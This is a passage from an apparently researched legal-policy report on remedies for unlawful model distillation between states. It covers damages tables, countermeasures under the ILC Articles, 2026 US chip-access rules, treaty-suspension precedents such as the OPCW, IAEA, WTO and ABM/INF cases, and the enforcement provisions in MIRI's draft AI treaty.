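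Collecting the money has been slow. The trial court ordered Hytera to pay a royalty instead of permanently banning its radios, but Hytera made its first payment only after the court held it in contempt (Critical Communications Review, 2025). In April 2024 the court temporarily banned Hytera's sales worldwide and fined it $1 million a day until it withdrew a competing lawsuit in Shenzhen. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal Motorola's trade secrets. That August, the court found that Hytera's newer H-Series radios still used them (Critical Comms, *Hytera continues to use Motorola's trade secrets, court finds*, 2025). Hytera still owed more than $370 million at that point, not counting the copyright award.

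Motorola had recovered $232 million from Hytera by 4 July 2026, nine years after suing, according to Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions recovers $232 million from Hytera*. State A should consider this delay if State B offers a royalty instead of deletion. The firm might also pay late, and its next model might contain the same weights.

### Adding up the claim in the example

Suppose State A and State B agree that a five-year licence for the derivatives would have cost $120 million, that the firm saved $300 million in development costs, and that State A claims $200 million in lost profits. The firm has used the derivatives for two years, and all the claimed losses fall within that period. State A proves that the breach caused 40% of these losses, or $80 million, and also proves $10 million in extra response costs.

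Adding everything that State A might ask for gives $630 million. The tribunal should award much less:

| Item | Claimed | If the firm keeps the models | If the firm deletes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profits, first two years | $200 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Licence fee | $120 million | $72 million | None |
| Development cost saved | $300 million | None | None |
| Extra response costs | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
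| **Total** | **$630 million** | **$162 million** | **$90 million** |

State A cannot recover both lost profits and a licence fee for the first two years. It could have earned the fee only by selling the firm a licence, and it would then have lost customers to the firm. At $24 million a year, the fee for those two years is $48 million, which is less than the $80 million in lost profits, so State A should claim the profits. If the firm keeps the models, State A can also claim the $72 million fee for the remaining three years, because that fee covers a different period.

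The compensation excludes the firm's saved development cost because State A did not lose that money. Adding it to the licence fee would also charge the firm twice for the same advantage, since avoiding that cost is a large part of what a licensee pays for.

Deletion therefore reduces the award by $72 million, because State A can't charge for future use that won't happen. Compensation for past losses stays the same. If State A values sole control of its weights over the next three years at more than $72 million, it should insist on deletion. If it cannot prove any lost profits, it can claim the two-year fee instead, for a total of $58 million after deletion, including response costs.

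Neither total includes future sales lost to public copies of the distilled model. State A could claim those losses, but it would have to show which customers switched to a public copy and would otherwise have stayed.

The tribunal could also adjust the totals. Under Article 39, it can take into account State A's own negligence, such as leaving the weights on an unprotected server. It may add interest, but not for any period in which State A is also compensated for the profits the same capital would have earned. Long delays can make interest the largest part of an award. Oyarzábal notes that in *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica*, an investor's property was worth $4.15 million when the state took it, but 22 years of interest raised the award to about $16 million.

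### Why security harm is hard to price

State A's greatest worry may be that the distilled model helps strangers attack its hospitals or power grid. Until an attack happens, the harm is mostly a risk, and its price depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a successful attack would cost $20 billion. The expected loss is $2 million if the published model raises the chance of such an attack by 0.01 percentage points, and $200 million if it raises the chance by 1 percentage point. A tribunal has no long record of similar releases to help it choose between these figures.

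Causation remains hard to prove after an attack, because the attacker made an independent choice and may have used several models, any of which might have been enough to carry out the attack. State A would need logs or seized computers to show that the distilled model made a difference. If the attack slowed the whole economy, State A might also be unable to recover that loss, because the Congo judgment left open whether international law compensates macroeconomic damage.

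Preventive spending is easier to value, but the ruling on Costa Rica's police posts suggests that a tribunal would reject a claim for the cost of general improvements to cyber defences. State A has a better claim for the cost of specific work, such as hiring contractors to fix a weakness that the distilled model is known to exploit. State A could also ask the tribunal to let it claim again if an attack occurs, instead of accepting a guess now as full payment.

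## Taking countermeasures

State B may lose the case and still not delete the weights or pay. No international police force exists to make it comply, so State A may have to apply pressure itself.

State A's simplest option is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation and so needs no legal excuse, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid. A countermeasure breaks an obligation that State A owes to State B, and is lawful only because State B broke the law first and has not put things right. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in Articles 49 to 54, and *Countermeasures* reproduces its commentary on them alongside later rulings.

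### Telling the two apart

A measure is classed as retorsion or a countermeasure according to whether it breaches an international obligation, not how harsh it is. An embargo that ruins an industry can still be retorsion if no treaty required the trade, but even a brief refusal to honour a treaty has to qualify as a countermeasure.

| Measure | Usual category | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
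| A company closes a customer's accounts | Neither, since a company is not a state | A government orders the closures despite a treaty promise of access |
| Entity List designation | Retorsion | A trade agreement forbids the restriction and no exception applies |
| Freeze of a private firm's assets | Often retorsion | An investment treaty protects the firm |
| Freeze of a state's own assets | Countermeasure | The UN Security Council requires the freeze |
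| US chip-access rule of November 2026 | Retorsion | A trade agreement forbids the restriction and no exception applies |

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American suppliers cannot sell to without a licence, which is hard to get. The WTO bans export restrictions as well as import restrictions, so a listing could break American trade obligations unless the security exception applies. If a panel rejected that defence, the United States would struggle to justify the listing as a countermeasure. WTO members have agreed to seek the organisation's permission before they retaliate for a breach of its rules. It is less clear whether a state may suspend trade obligations in response to a breach of another treaty. The European Communities called this a difficult question in the Mexican soft-drinks dispute, but Mexico had not defended its measures as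 countermeasures.

Asset freezes can also infringe the rights of private investors. Mexico taxed drinks made with a sweetener that American-owned companies produced, and said it was responding to American breaches of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. In *Corn Products* (2008), the tribunal held that NAFTA gave investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against the United States could not remove. State A should check whether it has an investment treaty with State B before it freezes the firm's bank accounts.

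### The American measures of 2026

The US government spent much of 2026 threatening sanctions over distillation, but its most important new restriction had a different stated purpose. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration could impose sanctions if it found foreign models "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). Bessent also said officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones, Fedasiuk reports. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model undetected. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the alarm backwards, according to Stanciuc's *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (2026).

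A month earlier, the administration had been reluctant to act. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relays a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved Entity List designations for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. American officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations, so a listing would not necessarily have been a response to distillation.

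The chip-access rule took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't escape the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

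Data centres already above the threshold had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American-owned buyers.

BIS (2026), the bureau's announcement of the rule, states that the purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. It does not accuse China of a breach, mention distillation or name anything China could do to have the rule lifted. A countermeasure needs both a breach and a demand, so the United States evidently did not design the rule as one. If it had, the rule's effect on the five other countries would be a problem, because a countermeasure against China cannot excuse a breach of trade obligations owed to Malaysia.

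Chinese developers have since reported delays, though the evidence comes from anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the launch to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

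The article appeared a week after the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. The companies' own safeguards are the better-supported cause, and those required no government action. Despite the delay, Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says it performs like models three or four times its size.

China's commerce ministry responded to the July threats by promising "all necessary measures", according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026) describes the statement as directed at American actions that harm China's interests. Chen and Li report that the ministry went further in September, promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed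 Chinese AI companies under the pretext of countering distillation.

The ministry may not have meant "countermeasures" in the technical sense. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law uses the word for visa refusals, which are retorsion, as well as for asset freezes. The difference could matter a great deal if the dispute escalates. If American sanctions break no obligation to China, China has no breach to respond to, so its response must be lawful in itself.

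### From breach to pressure

The finding has already established State B's breach, so State A has completed part of the procedure in Articles 49 to 54. It must then call on State B to stop any continuing breach and make reparation. The call should list the models to delete and the sum to pay, so that State B knows what would satisfy State A.

If State B does not comply, State A must notify it of the decision to take countermeasures and must offer to negotiate. The Commission allows a state to send the call and the notice close together or at the same time. Article 52 lets State A skip the notice and the offer, but not the call, if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. The Commission's example is a temporary freeze on money that the other state could move out of reach within hours.

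State A can then suspend one or more of its own obligations to State B. These obligations don't have to concern AI, or even technology, since a rule limited to the same subject would leave many injured states with nothing to suspend. But under Article 50, State A may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights, search State B's embassy, or ignore an agreed procedure for settling the dispute. It may still expel State B's diplomats, which diplomatic law allows anyway.

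The measure must target State B alone, although others may suffer from it. *Countermeasures* gives the example of a suspended trade agreement that drives companies into bankruptcy. Those companies, like third states, cannot complain unless they have rights of their own.

State A should also choose a measure it can reverse. Under Article 49, a countermeasure must, as far as possible, allow State A to resume performing the obligation. The Commission accepts that some effects are permanent, but says a state with several lawful and effective options should choose one that lets it resume performance. Closing a market for six months meets this standard much better than tearing down a jointly owned laboratory.

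State A may take or maintain the measure only to induce State B to comply, not to punish it, and Article 53 requires State A to stop once State B has complied. State B is not obliged to do the impossible, so State A cannot insist that every public copy of the distilled model disappear before it ends the measure.

State A and State B may disagree about whether State B has complied. In the *Hormones* dispute at the WTO, the European Communities said they had corrected an unlawful ban on hormone-treated beef, but the United States and Canada kept their retaliation in place. The WTO's Appellate Body observed in 2008 that, under Article 53, countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer has fully complied. If State B only swears that the weights are gone, State A can reasonably wait for the verifier's report. But if the weights are gone and State B has paid, continuing the countermeasures is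 unlawful, even if State A honestly doubts that State B has complied.

### Once a tribunal has the case

Article 52 requires the injured state to suspend countermeasures if the wrongful act has ceased and a case is pending before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. The Commission reasons that the court can order provisional measures, which protect the injured state in much the same way.

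Whether State A may maintain its countermeasures throughout the case therefore also depends on the earlier distinction between cessation and restitution. It may if keeping the weights is itself a breach. Otherwise it has to wait for the tribunal's decision.

The restriction applies only once a case is pending. A case before an arbitral tribunal is not pending until the states have set the tribunal up, which can take months. A complaint to the Security Council does not trigger the restriction, because the Council is a political body.

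A state that fails to take part in good faith loses this protection. The Commission's examples include failing to appear, disobeying an order for provisional measures and refusing to accept the final decision. State A could therefore resume its countermeasures if State B ignored the ruling, even while State B filed further requests with the same tribunal.

### How much pressure is proportionate

Article 51 requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. Tribunals therefore consider more than the two sides' relative losses.

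The leading example is a dispute between France and the United States over the size of aeroplanes. A 1946 agreement and a later exchange of notes let American airlines fly from the west coast to Paris via London. According to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), a New York University case summary, Pan American announced in 1978 that passengers would change to a smaller plane in London. France said the agreement forbade this and stopped the service. In response, the United States ordered a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles.

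The American measure would have cost the French side more than France's refusal cost Pan American. But in December 1978 the arbitrators held that the measure was not clearly disproportionate (*Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946*, 1978). They gave weight to the principle at stake, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries and a concession to France might have weakened them all. They also admitted that their assessment was very approximate. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, accepted the legal test but had serious doubts that the measure met it.

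In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Slovakia argued that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube could be justified as a countermeasure to Hungary's abandonment of work on the project. The International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that both countries had a right to use, with continuing damage to the surrounding environment. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was also unlawful because it was hard to reverse.

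Under these decisions, State A could put a high value on the principle that states must not copy controlled weights, especially if it has similar agreements with other countries. It could not cut off something that State B's population has an independent right to, such as water from a shared river. State A also has more latitude if it suspends a closely related obligation. The American measure, for example, concerned air routes between the same two regions. If State A chose a measure in an unrelated field, it could be asked why.

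Suppose State A has agreed to let companies from State B rent computing power in its data centres, and suspending the agreement would cost those companies $10 million a month. After nine months the cost would reach $90 million, the compensation that State A could expect if the firm deleted the models. Reaching that amount would not make the suspension unlawful, because State B would also still be withholding deletion, but State A would have to explain why it needed to continue. Suspending an aviation agreement worth $200 million a month to State B would be much harder to defend, because the cost would pass $90 million in two weeks.

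### Acting on a mistaken accusation

State A could have acted before the finding, because the law does not require a ruling first. But if a tribunal later found that State B had committed no breach, State A would itself have breached its obligations by taking the countermeasure. If it had suspended the computing agreement for six months, it could owe State B $60 million.

A state that takes countermeasures over a breach that did not happen cannot use its honest mistake as a defence. The *Air Services* arbitrators remarked that each state establishes its own legal position. The Commission does not accept that this makes a sincere belief enough, because the arbitrators also found that France had actually broken the agreement.

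Mexico had a related problem in *Corn Products*. The tribunal could not decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, because the United States was not a party to the case. Without a proven breach, Mexico's countermeasures defence failed on that ground too. A state may therefore need to prove the same breach separately in each forum where someone challenges its countermeasures.

Attribution is the greatest risk in a dispute like the current one, because the American advisory alleges only that China's government was aware of the activity. Washington might win every factual argument about the fraudulent accounts and still lose on this point. Retorsion is much safer for a government in that position because it requires no breach.

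### Destroying the weights remotely

If State B will not delete the weights, State A would find it hard to justify breaking into the firm's computers to delete them remotely, even after a finding.

Governments disagree about whether such an operation needs a justification. Britain has said since 2018 that sovereignty does not create a separate rule against cyber operations on another state's territory, although a coercive operation can still be an unlawful intervention. On that view, State A might argue that it breaks no rule by deleting files that State B had no right to protect. France, by contrast, said in 2019 that a state violates French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory by digital means. The African Union went further in 2024, treating any unauthorised access by a state to another state's computer systems as unlawful. The US State Department took a middle position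 in 2016, when it said that a remote operation on foreign computers is not automatically a violation but left open whether it could be one.

The *Corfu Channel* case supports the stricter position. After mines damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters in 1946, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage but also held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, rejecting Britain's argument that it was entitled to self-help. State A would likewise be entering another state's territory, though electronically, to remove something unlawful.

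State A would then have to defend the operation as a countermeasure, which must be intended to induce State B to comply. This requirement is a serious obstacle because remote destruction would do State B's work for it, which looks more like enforcement. In the Mexican soft-drinks case, a WTO panel noted that the Commission's Articles refer to inducing compliance, not enforcing it. State A could reply that partial destruction would persuade State B to destroy the remaining copies, but a tribunal would probably not believe this if the operation targeted every copy.

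Reversibility is less of an obstacle than it appears. Article 49 concerns whether State A can resume performing its obligation, and it could do so by leaving the firm's computers alone again. State B also can't complain much about losing a fine-tuned copy that a tribunal has already ordered it to destroy. But the Commission warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and destroying anything else would be a real loss. The three derivatives occupy a tiny part of the firm's storage, and the rest may contain its lawful models and its customers' records. Temporarily blocking the use of the weights would be easier to defend than deleting them.

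The ban on force would probably not apply to the deletion of a few files. Most governments that have published a view decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. The analysis would change if a hospital or an electricity network relied on the same machines, because the operation might then injure or kill people. It could also violate human rights that countermeasures must respect.

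If the firm keeps a backup in a third state, State C, State A could violate State C's sovereignty by destroying it, and State B's breach would not excuse that violation. State A may not know where the backups are until it has entered the system.

Even a lawful operation might leave State A worse off, because it could destroy the files and logs that an independent verifier needs, and State B could then claim that everything was gone. State A should therefore rule out remote destruction in ordinary cases. It would have the strongest case for acting if State B had rejected a final ruling and the firm was about to publish the fine-tuned copy. A narrow, temporary block might then qualify as an urgent measure to preserve State A's rights, but France and the African Union would probably disagree with a broader claim.

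States also differ over whether they must give warning before a cyber countermeasure. Britain says it does not always have to give notice when it responds to a covert intrusion, since a warning might expose its methods or let the other side prepare. The United States said in 2016 that a state must generally make a demand first. State A has little reason to skip the notice or the demand, because the litigation has already made the dispute public.

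### Help from other states

State A's allies can always use retorsion against State B. Whether they can take countermeasures depends first on which obligation State B broke. If State B broke a promise made to State A alone, the allies have no legal claim. If it broke a treaty obligation that protects an interest shared by all the parties, Article 48 lets the other parties demand that State B stop the breach and repair the injury. Article 54 leaves open whether they can suspend their own obligations to State B if it refuses.

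The Commission left the question open in 2001 because it found practice limited and inconsistent. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, several states imposed trade sanctions on it at Britain's request, and European countries also suspended its rights under agreements on textiles, mutton and lamb. In 1986 the United States immediately suspended South African Airways' landing rights over apartheid, contrary to an aviation agreement. But when the Netherlands stopped treaty payments to Suriname after a violent crackdown in 1982, it relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, not a right to take countermeasures.

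Supporters of collective measures can now cite stronger state practice. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central-bank reserves, although Russia had not invaded any of their countries. But a copied model is a much weaker basis for collective measures than a war of aggression, which is one of the gravest breaches of international law.

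States also disagree about collective countermeasures against cyber operations. Estonia said in 2019 that states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation, which would help small countries that cannot respond alone. France rejected collective countermeasures that year. Canada concluded in 2022 that there was not yet enough state practice to support them, though it accepted that states may assist an injured state on request. State A would have a stronger legal position if it took any countermeasure itself and asked its allies for technical help or retorsion.

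### A lawful sequence for State A

In this example, the tribunal has issued the sample deletion order and awarded $90 million, and State A chooses to suspend the computing agreement as its countermeasure. State A has made no WTO commitment on that computing service, and no other treaty bars the suspension.

| Time | What happens | State A's response |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The tribunal issues its order | Calls on State B to delete the models and pay, and ends voluntary research exchanges |
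| Day 14 | The firm misses the deadline for listing its files | Asks State B for an explanation |
| Day 21 | State B refuses to enforce the order | Gives notice that it will suspend the agreement on day 51, and offers talks |
| Day 51 | Talks have failed | Suspends access for commercial AI companies, but not for hospitals |
| Later | The verifier confirms deletion, but State B has not paid | Restores most access |
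| Finally | State B pays | Restores all access |

State A can end the research exchanges on the first day because it never promised them. The 30-day notice is longer than the law requires, but it gives State B time to reconsider and helps State A show that it did not act hastily. State A should keep a record of each letter and meeting in case State B later challenges the suspension.

Exempting hospitals reduces the risk to human rights and keeps the pressure on the industry that benefited from the breach. State A should review the cost of the suspension every month. It can keep some restrictions after the weights are deleted, because a state may also use countermeasures to obtain reparation. However, unpaid reparation alone justifies less pressure than unpaid reparation combined with continued possession of the weights.

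If State B returns to the tribunal in good faith, State A must suspend the measure once the breach has stopped. State A should state these conditions in its original notice, so that State B knows how to regain access.

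## Suspending treaty benefits

If State B broke a treaty, State A may be able to withhold the benefits that treaty gives State B, such as access to chips, use of shared models or a vote. State A can rely on the general law of treaties or on a clause in the treaty itself. The general law is slow and rather blunt, so chemical, nuclear and trade agreements have their own rules.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, sets the general rule. The United States never ratified the Convention, but the International Court of Justice treats Article 60 as largely customary law, which also applies to states that aren't parties to the Convention.

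### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 applies only to a material breach. A state commits one if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The test therefore depends on the importance of the provision, not the amount of damage. A ban on unlawful derivatives would surely be essential to a treaty on model weights, while a deadline for annual reports might not be. The finding in the example establishes a breach but not whether it was material, so State A should ask the tribunal to rule on that too.

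| Who may act | Extra condition | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| The other party to a two-party treaty | None | Suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part |
| All the other parties to a larger treaty | They agree unanimously | Suspend all or part of the treaty, or end it, either with the state in breach or among everyone |
| One party to a larger treaty | The breach specially affects it | Suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and the state in breach |
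| Any other party to a larger treaty | The breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend all or part of its own obligations, even towards innocent parties |

In a treaty with many parties, State A could suspend its obligations to State B because the firm copied State A's model in particular, but it could not end the treaty alone. To suspend their own obligations, State A's allies would have to meet the condition in the last row. That condition suits disarmament treaties because if one party secretly rearms, every other party is less safe keeping its promise. A treaty that capped the capabilities of everyone's models might qualify, but one that only protected each state's secrets probably wouldn't.

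Suspending the whole treaty would also release State B, the state in breach, from its treaty duties to keep its firms from copying State A's next model and to admit inspectors at State A's request. State A should therefore suspend only the benefits and leave the prohibitions and inspections in force. During the suspension, State A must not obstruct the treaty's resumption, for example by dismantling a shared data centre.

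The Convention's notice procedure is slow. State A must tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months unless the matter is especially urgent. If nobody objects, it can suspend the treaty by a formal written instrument. If State B objects on the last day, the two have 12 months to find a peaceful solution. If they fail, either can request conciliation. Appointing the five conciliators can take four months, and they have a year to report. The process could last 31 months and end in a recommendation that neither state has to accept. Lawyers disagree about whether State A may suspend the treaty in the meantime. A treaty with its own binding tribunal avoids most of this delay.

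Hungary's case shows the danger of acting too early. In May 1992 it gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending their Danube treaty. The International Court of Justice held that the notice was premature because Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the river that October.

Suspension under Article 60 temporarily releases State A from its obligation, so, unlike with a countermeasure, State A commits no breach that needs excusing. Article 60 also does not require the suspension to be proportionate or aimed at making State B comply. But it covers only the treaty that State B breached, so State A would still need a countermeasure to suspend a separate agreement on renting computing power.

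### Syria's lost votes

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out graduated responses to noncompliance. If a state misses a deadline for correcting a problem, the conference of all the parties may restrict or suspend the state's rights until it complies. If prohibited activities could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures. It must refer especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

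*States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention, first suspended a member's rights in 2021, when it suspended Syria's. Investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

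The conference then suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office, as OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) records. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria still had to declare and destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors.

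Reuters (2026) called the loss of rights "largely symbolic", and it did not change the Assad government's behaviour. In November 2023 the conference took collective measures, for the first time according to OPCW (2023), by recommending that members stop supplying Syria with certain precursor chemicals and related equipment. Serious cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

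Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026 through a decision that 67 states sponsored and the Council adopted by consensus (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but 19 of 26 outstanding issues were still unresolved (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). In November 2025, the conference had bypassed this requirement by letting the Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) also states that the change sets no precedent.

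The OPCW's members were probably right to reward the new government, but they had to rewrite their own condition to do it. A treaty on model weights should return benefits in stages, because an all-or-nothing test gives a cooperative state nothing until the last problem is solved.

### Withholding and recalling nuclear supplies

Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board of Governors can curtail or suspend nuclear assistance, including help from individual members, if the state receiving it breaks the conditions and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time. The Board can also call for the return of materials and equipment. For persistent violations, the General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation.

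The Board used its power over assistance on 10 June 1994, when it suspended technical aid to North Korea. Whitaker's *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea* (1994) says it did so because the country would not let inspectors look for evidence of a secret bomb programme. The Independent reported that only medical help continued. North Korea immediately said it would ask the two remaining inspectors to leave. In a letter to the US secretary of state, reproduced in IAEA (1994), it called the decision unjust and said normal relations with the agency were now impossible. IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* records that North Korea left the agency three days after the vote.

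The agency had little assistance to withdraw, and North Korea could threaten the inspections. North Korea froze its plutonium programme that October only after the United States offered new benefits, including two power reactors and regular fuel oil shipments. State A should be wary of suspending a minor benefit if State B can retaliate by expelling the verifier.

US nuclear cooperation agreements offer a closer parallel to a claim over derivatives. Since 1978, US law has required most of them to give the United States the right to demand the return of supplied material and equipment, and of any "special nuclear material", such as plutonium, produced with them. The right applies if the other state explodes a nuclear device, or ends or violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Congress passed the requirement four years after India tested a device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied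 reactor that used American heavy water.

Plutonium made in a supplied reactor may contain nothing the supplier sent, just as a distilled model may contain none of its teacher's weights. In both cases, the claim depends on how the material or model was made. Some agreements assign mixed material by proportion. If American uranium makes up 30% of the fuel in a reactor from another supplier, 30% of the resulting plutonium falls under the agreement. The earlier sample deletion order treats training data in much the same way, although a distilled model can't be physically divided into shares.

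The United States is not known to have used its right of return. Moving spent fuel is dangerous and expensive, and some agreements require the supplier to pay compensation, which the 2008 agreement with India sets at fair market value. Deleting weights is far cheaper, but confirming that they were deleted is harder than weighing returned plutonium.

### Antigua's permission to retaliate

If a state that loses a World Trade Organization dispute does not comply in time and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to suspend trade obligations worth no more than the harm it suffered. It should normally suspend obligations in the sector where the violation occurred. If that is impracticable or ineffective, it can suspend obligations in other sectors and, if the circumstances are serious enough, under another WTO agreement, including the one on intellectual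 property.

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 90,000 people, asked to suspend obligations worth $3.4 billion a year after winning the *US – Gambling* case. The United States put the figure at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Their estimate was low partly because a majority assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its market for online betting on horse races.

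The arbitrators also let Antigua suspend American intellectual-property rights, since tariffs would have hurt its own consumers far more than the United States. Antigua could, for instance, have let local companies sell American films or software without paying the rights holders. It received final authorisation in January 2013 and discussed such a scheme, but is not known to have carried it out. By December 2026 it had left about $290 million of permitted retaliation unused. The United States had moved to withdraw its gambling commitment rather than honour it.

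Antigua had good reasons to hesitate. Other countries could have blocked exports of the unlicensed copies, and its small economy, which depends on American tourists, had much to lose from a dispute with the United States. If State A were similarly small, it would do better with a clause requiring every chip supplier in the treaty to suspend deliveries.

A WTO-style limit would also restrict how much State A could withhold. State A proved $80 million in lost profits over two years, so if the treaty measured harm by lost profits, it could withhold benefits worth at most $40 million a year. That might be too little to make State B give up a model worth more.

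### A radar and a missile

Two disputes between Washington and Moscow are closer to a deletion order, because the United States demanded the destruction of a prohibited object as a condition of continuing arms control. The demand worked for a radar but not for a missile.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. American lawmakers visited the unfinished site in 1987. The next year the United States said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and reserved the right to declare a material breach. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar. Its foreign minister publicly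 admitted the violation a month later, and the Soviets then demolished the radar.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing one, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 480 kilometres. In December 2018 the United States declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, which meant verifiably destroying the missiles, their launchers and related equipment. Russia displayed a missile to foreign officials the next month, but they could not determine its range by looking at it, and the United States did not attend.

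On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended the treaty. It ended on 2 August, and Russia kept the 9M729 missile that the United States had called a violation.

One difference between the cases was that the radar was easier to observe than the missile. Satellite images could show the radar's position, orientation and demolition. The 9M729 was mobile and resembled a permitted missile, and inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. Even if Russia had scrapped some missiles, the United States would have struggled to confirm that none remained.

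The incentives differed even more. The radar was unfinished, and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who had inherited the project, wanted better relations and a new arms treaty. Russia, by contrast, had already deployed the 9M729. It also had little reason to think that destroying its missiles would save the INF Treaty, because President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave.

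Weights are more like the missile than the radar, because they are easy to hide and useful as soon as the firm has them. State A can't change that, but it can avoid the American mistake of 2018 by committing in advance to restore specific benefits once State B complies. A change of leadership in State B may also help. The Soviet and Syrian admissions both came from leaders who could blame their predecessors, though two cases are not much evidence.

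### The remedies in MIRI's draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a detailed proposal for an AI treaty with enforcement rules, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The proposed treaty aims to stop anyone from building such a system, not to protect one state's weights from another.

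Under Article XI of the draft, a state must acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". The list is open-ended but does not mention deleting weights, paying compensation or suspending votes.

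A bigger problem is that the United States or China could apparently block a Council finding against itself. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the Council would initially consist of these two states and act by unanimous consensus. Article XI has no exception for a member accused of a violation. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, avoids this problem with a 15-member council that takes most decisions by majority.

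Protective Actions under Article XII can include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing facilities. States should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. A state that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended or the target state has verifiably given up the hardware. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

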